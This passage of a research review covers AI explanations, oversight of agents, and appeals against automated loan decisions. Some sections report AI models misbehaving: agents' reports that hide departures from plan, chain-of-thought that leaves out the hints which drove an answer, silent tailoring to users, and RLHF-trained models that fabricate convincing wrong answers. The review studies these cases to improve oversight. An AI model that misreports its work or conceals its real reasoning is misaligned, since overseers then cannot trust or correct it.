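| Questions about the case answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |

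Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which supports disclosure. The summary's further advantage over the log is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The summary saved about five seconds per decision. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

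Every summary in this experiment was accurate. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and that someone still needs to test whether reviewers would notice. The *Singapore Consensus* also mentions attacks that would show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

Agents' summaries of their own work leave out most of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This figure overstates the gap because the method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" counted once even if the agent had run them ten times. A good summary also has to omit routine steps.

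More worryingly, reports covered the same share of actions whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so readers can't infer from a short report that something went wrong. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it. A developer who compares the report with the plan but doesn't open the log could miss those departures.

Links to sources let the overseer check particular claims, but they don't show what the agent failed to look for. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. With the standard log, people overlooked small mistakes. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

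The team then tried three summaries. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, more with citations, and the most with a list of what the task required. People who missed an error often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, a new screen set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The samples are small, but as with written rationales, a tidy account of how the agent worked can reassure people about a wrong result.

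*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping actions by goal and letting users step in while the agent works. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested when those checks should happen. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 30, 27 steps need redoing if the user finds it at the end, but only seven if the user finds it in a check after step 10. In an experiment with 48 people, checks at calculated points cut the time to finish a task correctly by 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them to a single check at the end. Well-placed checks can therefore save time, at least when the agent makes frequent mistakes.

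### Weighing the costs

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how the downsides depend on how common errors are. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. With the short description, they would stop four or five of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 80 safe ones. With the linked summary, they would stop seven or eight and wrongly refuse about 140. At the median times, the work would take about nine hours with the linked summary, compared with four and a half with the short description.

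Stopping three more unsafe actions would thus mean nearly 60 more wrong refusals and almost five more hours of the overseer's time. That is worth it if the actions could delete a customer database, but not if they only overwrite a temporary file. The best argument for ranking requests by risk is that the overseer can spend the extra 17 seconds or so on each request where a mistake would be hard to undo.

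The benefits may also shrink over time. Most of these experiments lasted a few dozen decisions at most, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment were already refusing fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. An organisation can test whether its reviewers still check by occasionally including a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they refuse after a month and after a year.

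## Do explanations describe the real reasons for a decision?

A clear and convincing explanation can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the output. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and a language model then writes that her short credit history and the large sum she requested justify the refusal. Both facts are in her file, and a reviewer would find the reasons sensible. But if she built up a longer history and asked for less, the system would refuse her again.

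The written rationales in the mole experiment could have been faithful only by luck, because GPT-4V hadn't made the predictions itself.

The applicant needs a faithful explanation to know which entry to correct, and an auditor needs one to look for discrimination. Faithfulness matters less to a reviewer who can check the answer itself.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Even a bank that wants to give the real reason for a refusal may find more than one possible reason. Suppose its system adds 4 points for every €100 of monthly income and 4 for every year of recorded credit history, then subtracts 1 for every €1,000 requested. It approves anyone with at least 96 points. An applicant who earns €2,400 a month, has no recorded credit history and wants €20,000 scores 96 + 0 − 20 = 76, so she is refused.

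The bank has to compare her with other applicants to work out which feature counted against her most. One method uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average of all applicants.

| | This applicant | Just passed | All applicants | Points lost against "just passed" | Points lost against "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,500 | €3,200 | 4 | 32 |
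| Recorded credit history | 0 years | 4 years | 3 years | 16 | 12 |
| Loan requested | €20,000 | €18,000 | €15,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Total score | 76 | 98 | 125 | 22 | 49 |

The first method identifies credit history as the main reason, and the second identifies income. Both describe the same formula correctly. People who only just pass also have modest incomes, so her income differs little from theirs.

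The choice matters if her record is wrong, for example because it leaves out her ten years of credit history abroad. Counting those years would add 40 points and get her the loan. A letter that named credit history would point her to the mistake, but one that named only income would suggest she needs a better-paid job. Printing the top two reasons would solve the problem here, but in a system with dozens of features, those two could still leave out the one that is recorded incorrectly.

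US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and official guidance gives both of these comparisons as examples of how to find them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favour a comparison close to the pass mark. They argue that the refusal letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and show her where she fell short.

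### What could "principal reasons" mean?

In the example above, each feature affects the score separately. In more complex models, features interact, and choosing a baseline is no longer enough to determine which reasons rank highest. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

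Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which reasons to print. It changes the applicant's features, one at a time, to match those of an approved reference applicant, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Whichever of the two interacting features changes first lowers the risk score by all 4 points, and the other then lowers it by none, so each gets an average of 2. A letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and credit enquiries. Correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of those two. If the bank had recorded that history wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

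Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a 4-point penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Each feature then appears to have no effect, and the letter might mention neither.

"Principal reasons" could therefore mean the features that contributed most to the score, or those that would help the applicant most if corrected. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purposes of the letter support both readings, and that nothing in the rules decides between them.

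Researchers' tests of faithfulness give conflicting results in a similar way. The comprehensiveness test removes the features named in an explanation and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those features and measures how much of the score remains. In the either-or example, a letter naming one of the two bad features would do well on sufficiency, because that feature alone triggers the penalty, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing.

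Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight such tests, which differ in the inputs they compare, the model responses they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The paper proves that three of the best-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. That is convincing, but it leaves the bank free to choose among many tests, so its assurance that its letters are faithful means little unless it also names the test it used. For an applicant looking for errors, a good test would check whether the letter names the entries whose correction could reverse the refusal.

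### How often does written reasoning mention the real cause?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe the true cause of an answer directly, so they introduce a known cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched. Rates ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's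 Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
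| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The figure for the first hint may be low partly because only about one answer in nine changed when that hint was added. A larger share of those changes may have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. When Young scored the same cases by searching for keywords and sending the unclear ones to a panel of AI judges, the overall figure rose to 82.6%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. In all of these tests, a substantial share of the reasoning left out the planted cause.

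The visible answers omitted the hint much more often than the reasoning did. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which probably draws on much of the same data, found that in 55.4% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned it but the answer didn't. Short answers have to omit some things, but a bank's letter is more like the answer than the reasoning, so an applicant would see the version that omits more.

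### When the cause is in a retrieved document

Young put the hints in the question itself, whereas a system that reviews loans would get much of its information from documents it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with hints about the user's views. The hints appeared in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had called, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

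The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's views without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the user's views × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records the decision to follow them in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) are tailored to the user without the reasoning recording it. For all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information about the user came through a tool. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material.

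Gema and colleagues found that telling the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. With this instruction, the difference in silent tailoring between information from tools and information in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because silent tailoring rose when the information was in the user's message.

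They then asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify the tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added one or two percentage points when the information came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came through a tool. The study tested political and ethical preferences, so the figures may not apply to facts about a borrower. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a system's reasoning as a full record of what it used from a file.

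### Omitting a cause or giving a false one

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it had overlooked, and the model might then find good reasons to choose it. The stated reasoning would be incomplete, but those reasons could still have produced the answer.

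Other tests therefore check whether the reasoning affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes, among other things, altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably took its answer straight from the question without using the reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. In every model tested except GPT-4o, the step-by-step reasoning stayed very similar when the model gave opposite answers to the same question, and only the final attribution changed.

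*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across its models and datasets, so a reviewer can't use unfaithfulness to sort right answers from wrong ones. The final step of the reasoning did tend to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer, so unfaithfulness may indicate low confidence.

A more practical test is to change the input and check whether the explanation predicts what the system does, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues do in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code containing two values named "max" and "min", and got the range of possible results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names had misled it. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

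A full investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI agent predict the effect of an edit. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked better, and the skill carried over to new kinds of cases. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

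A bank could test a refusal letter the same way, by adding ten years of credit history to the file and seeing whether the decision changes. The applicant can't run this test herself because she has no access to the system.

### Rewarding approval can produce better excuses

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high scores from the second. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this process may reward answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

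Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded story answers based on two kinds of approval. They had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how people had checked the code. Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

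| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewarded by ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, rewarded by general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. The story model had made up evidence before training, but after training its fabrications were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

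In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll cast doubt on what caused this. They report that the rating model never saw the stories, and that the model in training saw only a short opening, which in more than 85% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and learned to give convincing answers instead. When they fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that the general risk is real.

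*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They argue that many developers cut texts short and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

We can therefore learn little about ordinary training from the percentages, but they do show what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts. A bank would create that situation if it trained its letter-writing model on how satisfied refused applicants were, because applicants can't see how the system scored them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports this concern, finding that rewarding models only for how far they shifted beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Rewarding honest methods as well, along with clearer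 guidance and a better starting model, made the models both more persuasive and better behaved.

### Training a model to be checkable

The opposite approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct.
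2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role is there to expose the verifier's weaknesses, so that the helpful prover can't succeed with a merely plausible solution.

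The researchers also tested whether people benefited by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correctness, its solutions became largely unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When it trained with the verifier, contractors judged its helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's and much more often correct. Sneaky solutions became harder to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

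The prover was less accurate when trained to write checkable solutions, solving about 60% of the problems compared with 80% when trained for correctness alone. The method also needed problems with known answers, which a bank doesn't have for new loans.

Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish checkable solutions from explanations of how a model reasoned. A proof can be easy to verify even if the model found the answer in some other way. Training models to write checkable solutions may help an overseer catch a wrong answer, but it won't show an applicant why the system refused her.

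Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Together, the two models got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the 2024 method. The study used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. It calls the second model "faithful" when it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer.

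Replacing human checkers with AI doesn't remove the problem of persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of other models' answers. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations misled them no more than plain ones did, much as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment with people.

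### Does disclosure make the discloser more honest?

The institution that explains a decision usually has an interest in how people react to it. A bank would prefer fewer appeals, and when several explanations are defensible, it can choose the one that best reassures the reader.

One proposed safeguard is to require whoever gives the advice or explanation to disclose any conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. In their experiment, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and some of the people they advised knew this. Advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

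The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect their advice to be discounted, and they may feel free to pursue their own interest once they have given a warning. The same team ran further experiments on both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Later results are mixed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers also had a reputation to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that other laboratory experiments found benefits, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the harm. They doubt many of the favourable results because those experiments made it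 unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain is not a neutral judge of this evidence, since he helped run the original study.

The participants in these experiments were individuals giving personal advice. A bank's automated letters involve no guilty conscience to relieve, but the strategic motive applies more easily to a bank. A bank that prints "an AI system helped make this decision" at the top of a letter might take less care over the reasons below it, though none of these experiments tested that.

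Giving the points against an answer as well as those for it may be a better safeguard than a warning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. Explanations that only supported the answer led people to accept more wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against. A bank's refusal letter could similarly list what counted in the applicant's favour. The bank could also commit to one baseline and one way of ranking reasons before any applications arrive.

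## What does an affected person need to correct or appeal a decision?

A loan applicant earns €42,000 a year, but the bank has recorded €24,000 because someone swapped two digits. The bank's system rejects her application, and the refusal letter includes an accurate counterfactual explanation: the system would have approved the loan if her income had been €30,000.

If she takes the refusal as correct, she can read the explanation as advice on recourse, which is to earn €6,000 more and apply again. Because she already earns more than €30,000, the explanation is also a clue that the bank made a mistake, but she may assume that the bank counts income differently, perhaps after tax or without her bonus. If the bank also prints the income figure it used, €24,000, she can compare it with her payslips and has a firm ground for appeal.

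| What the bank writes | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your income was too low." | Earn more, without knowing how much |
| "With €6,000 more a year, we would have approved the loan." | Earn €6,000 more |
| "With an income of €30,000, we would have approved the loan." | Earn more, or wonder why €42,000 wasn't enough |
| "We recorded your income as €24,000." | Correct the record, without knowing whether that changes the decision |
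| "We recorded your income as €24,000. With €30,000, we would have approved the loan." | Correct the record and argue that the bank should reverse the refusal |

All five versions accurately describe what the bank did. Only the last gives her both the error and a reason to think it mattered.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse is cooperative and contestation is adversarial. An applicant seeking recourse wants the same thing as a bank that would like to lend to her later. An applicant who contests a refusal is looking for a mistake that the bank might prefer her not to find. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually depends on things she can't change, such as her age or ethnicity.

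### What counterfactuals were meant to do

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the original case for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. A bank can find counterfactuals by trying different inputs, so it doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Most people can also follow a sentence about what would have happened if their income had been higher.

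This was an advance on telling people that they "did not meet our criteria". Wachter and colleagues (2017) also discussed errors in a person's record, like the swapped digits. However, Freiesleben, Meding and König object in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that Wachter and colleagues hadn't worked out when an appeal based on a counterfactual should succeed. Later technical research concentrated on recourse.

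Many lenders instead send a list of the features that counted most, which often fails even to show people how they could get approved. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained lending models on three public datasets and produced such lists for everyone the models refused. In one dataset of 5,842 people, a simple model refused 56%. Of those, 41% could have been approved by changing one feature and 37% only by changing several together. The other 22% could not have been approved through any change open to them. Two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, each listed four features per person. In 77% of SHAP's lists and 93% of LIME's, none of the four features would have led to approval if changed alone. These figures were lower in the largest dataset, at 42% to 66% depending on the method and model.

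Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the share of possible changes to each that would win approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could cut the number of loans to two, one or none. The model would approve two of those three options, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0, because nobody can change it.

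This is a better guide to recourse, but it could make an appeal harder. In another of the paper's examples, a model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. The paper suggests withholding explanations from people who cannot change the result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. Those applicants would never learn that they were refused because of their age, although that might be their best ground for complaint.

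### Three decisions about one applicant

An applicant who says that a refusal is wrong could mean that she would have repaid the loan, or that the bank misjudged the facts. Freiesleben and colleagues separate these claims by comparing three decisions about the same person:

- **The decision the true outcome warrants**, written d\*. The bank should approve her if she would in fact repay.
- **The decision her true features warrant**, written d(x). The bank should approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for her true details, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those details repays, and τ is the lowest chance the bank will accept.
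- **The decision the bank actually makes**, written d̂(x̃). The bank approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for her recorded details and p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance.

Suppose the bank's threshold τ is 80% and the applicant would in fact repay.

| Decision | Basis | Chance of repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d\* | What she would really do | Not needed | Approve |
| d(x) | Income of €42,000, true chance | 90% | Approve |
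| d̂(x̃) | Income of €24,000, model's estimate | 70% | Refuse |

The refusal is "normatively contestable" because it differs from d\*, and "epistemically contestable" because it differs from d(x). A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. If the record were correct and the true chance of repayment were 75%, the bank would be right to refuse under its own rule. But out of 100 such applicants, 75 would have repaid. The decision would be normatively wrong for each of them, and none could prove it in advance.

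These definitions hold the bank to its own aims. An applicant who thinks an 80% threshold is too strict, or that the bank shouldn't consider her postcode at all, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave such ethical objections aside.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove the refusal wrong

In data on German borrowers, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make someone a safer borrower, so the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

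They prove the general point with an invented model. Every applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve anyone above 50%. For low scores, the model wrongly estimates twice the true chance. In a slight variation on their example, someone with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while someone with 0.26 gets 52% and is approved. Both applicants' true chances are below 50%, so the approval was wrong, the refusal was right, and an appeal against the refusal should fail.

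Feature weights can be even weaker evidence. For high scores, the same model's estimate falls as the true chance rises. It estimates 80% for someone whose true chance is 60%, and 60% for someone whose true chance is 70%. An explanation would show the score counting in the wrong direction, but the bank is right to approve both people because their estimates and true chances are all above 50%.

The paper makes a similar argument about rules such as "applicants with little in their current account who want a long loan are refused". A rule that conflicts with common sense shows at most that the model decides wrongly about someone similar to the applicant. Nearly every model does that, so the conflict is weak evidence of an error in the applicant's own case. It may not reveal an error about anyone, because common sense can be wrong. For example, a bank may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old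 differently even if they are otherwise alike.

The German example comes from a very poor model. The researchers let a decision tree grow until it overfitted the data, and it was right 68% of the time. Since 70% of the borrowers were good risks, approving everyone would have done better. Such obvious oddities are probably rarer in the models banks use.

The conclusion also depends on what the applicant has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they require only the second. By that standard, a letter saying that a larger loan would have been approved is a good reason to review the decision.

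### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence about the applicant's own case and identify three kinds.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, so the same data can produce different models with about the same accuracy. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 35 would approve the applicant while 65 would refuse her. If refusal is correct, 35 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 65 are wrong. The smallest possible share of wrong models is therefore

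min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(35%, 65%) = 35%

The paper treats this as a lower limit on the probability that the decision is wrong. More exactly, that probability is the chance that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong, before anyone knows its answer. If she should be refused the loan, her refusal was correct however many other models disagree. A split of 35 to 65 is therefore a strong reason for a person to decide the case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan automatically. Agreement among the models would not prove the bank right either, because all 100 would use the same wrong income figure.

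**Wrong feature values.** A bank may refuse an applicant because it has the wrong figure for her income. If she proves that she earns €42,000 and the system approves her application when the bank runs it again, the bank could defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Other mistakes of this kind include an outdated employment status, a debt counted twice, or a court record belonging to someone with the same name. The applicant usually knows only the details she supplied herself, so the bank has to show her the other data it used.

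Rerunning the application matters because a higher income doesn't always help. In the study by Cheon and colleagues, one applicant had a recorded monthly income of 4,100 and, with everything else unchanged, would have been approved only if that income were at least 581 lower. So €42,000 might not be enough, even though €30,000 would have been.

An affected person may have evidence that the system overlooked. If a detector flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. A loan applicant with ten years of credit history abroad can produce statements from a foreign bank. If the model can't use these statements as input, the applicant must persuade a person that they change her chance of repaying.

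In support, the paper proves that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. Real reviewers don't use information that well, and applicants will submit only the documents that help them, so the bank still has to judge how much weight to give the evidence. It has most reason to consider the evidence when its model is inaccurate or the prediction for that case is uncertain.

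Banks could object that training extra models and reading every submission is expensive, and that outsiders might learn trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't support appeals, it may be doubtful whether it should automate the decision at all. Printing the values already in the file also costs far less than training 100 models, and it would have exposed the swapped digits.

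### Which errors can a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote approach the problem from the other side, asking what a counterfactual can contribute to an appeal against three common errors.

A counterfactual explanation can help most with discrimination. If an employer's system would have offered someone an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that alone may justify a demand to reconsider. Usually the person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, failed employers' personality tests and filed a discrimination lawsuit. He would have needed the counterfactual "with a better test result, you would have got an interview" and evidence that his disorder had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the job.

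The employer may also supply the wrong counterfactual. Many changes can reverse the same refusal, and an employer could truthfully say that more work experience would have done so while leaving out that a different race would have too. Testing race and sex separately isn't enough, because a system might reject a woman who isn't white and reverse that decision only if both facts were different. Two suspect features give three combinations to test, and five give 31, even if each feature has just one alternative value.

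A counterfactual can also show that a general pattern doesn't fit a particular person. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. He needs considerable medical knowledge to see this. Even if he shows that the model's reason is bad, its prediction may still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

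Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing data errors. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debt-to-income ratio as above its maximum. A counterfactual that gives the maximum would alert her to the error, since she can work out that her ratio is lower. But the bank might just as easily send one about the size of her deposit, which would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm that its record is correct.

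Legal experts reached similar conclusions about such explanations. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed nine of them several explanations of an invented loan refusal. One wrote that a counterfactual let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly, though this may have been possible because the researchers had printed the customer's recorded details beside it. Another could not see how the explanation would help anyone assess discrimination. One said that a chart ranking the features that mattered across all customers gave no basis for a coherent argument.

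The experts gave nearly the same answers for a customer the system had rightly refused and one it had wrongly refused, so the explanations may not have exposed the mistake. But the researchers had asked them to judge the explanations, not to look for errors, and nine people are too few to be sure.

### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them. Behm could have asked what would have happened if he had scored better on the personality test, and then if he had been of a different race. The employer could no longer select only the answers that suited it. People could also use facts about themselves that employers and banks don't know.

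In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a similar scheme in more detail. An affected person would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the system that made the decision. In his example, a hiring system scores Maria, aged 58, at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria wouldn't automatically get the job.

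Tests are limited because someone with unlimited access could copy the model or infer private information about other people. With a limit, though, users can waste their tests. Huang and Grote compare these users to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it matters. Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart suggests unannounced inspections.

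The applicant with the swapped digits would need only one test, with an income of €42,000, but she might never think of it if the test page were blank. If the page opened with her recorded details filled in, she would see the mistake before running a test.

### Evidence, a forum, a standard and a remedy

Even a perfect explanation does not give an applicant most of what they need to appeal. Stewart lists five ways an appeal can fail, each of which needs a different solution.

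| What goes wrong | In the loan case | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank refuses her without a reason | An explanation |
| No evidence | It blames her income but won't show the figure | Access to the record, similar cases or tests |
| No forum | She can prove the error, but nobody will hear her | A route of appeal |
| No standard | A reviewer looks again, but no rule says what she must prove | Published criteria |
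| No remedy | The bank admits the error and leaves the refusal in place | A duty to correct the record and decide again |

The best explanation solves the first problem, and part of the second if it includes the recorded values. The letter can also name the appeal body, the deadline and the standard of proof, but only if the bank or the law has established them.

Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries to see which obstacles matter in practice. People succeeded in 101 (93%) of the 109 finished cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they had none. (Another table in the paper gives one success in 13 for cases without evidence.) Once people had evidence, the quality of the explanation made no visible difference, and 94% succeeded whether they had a detailed explanation or none. All four people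 who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

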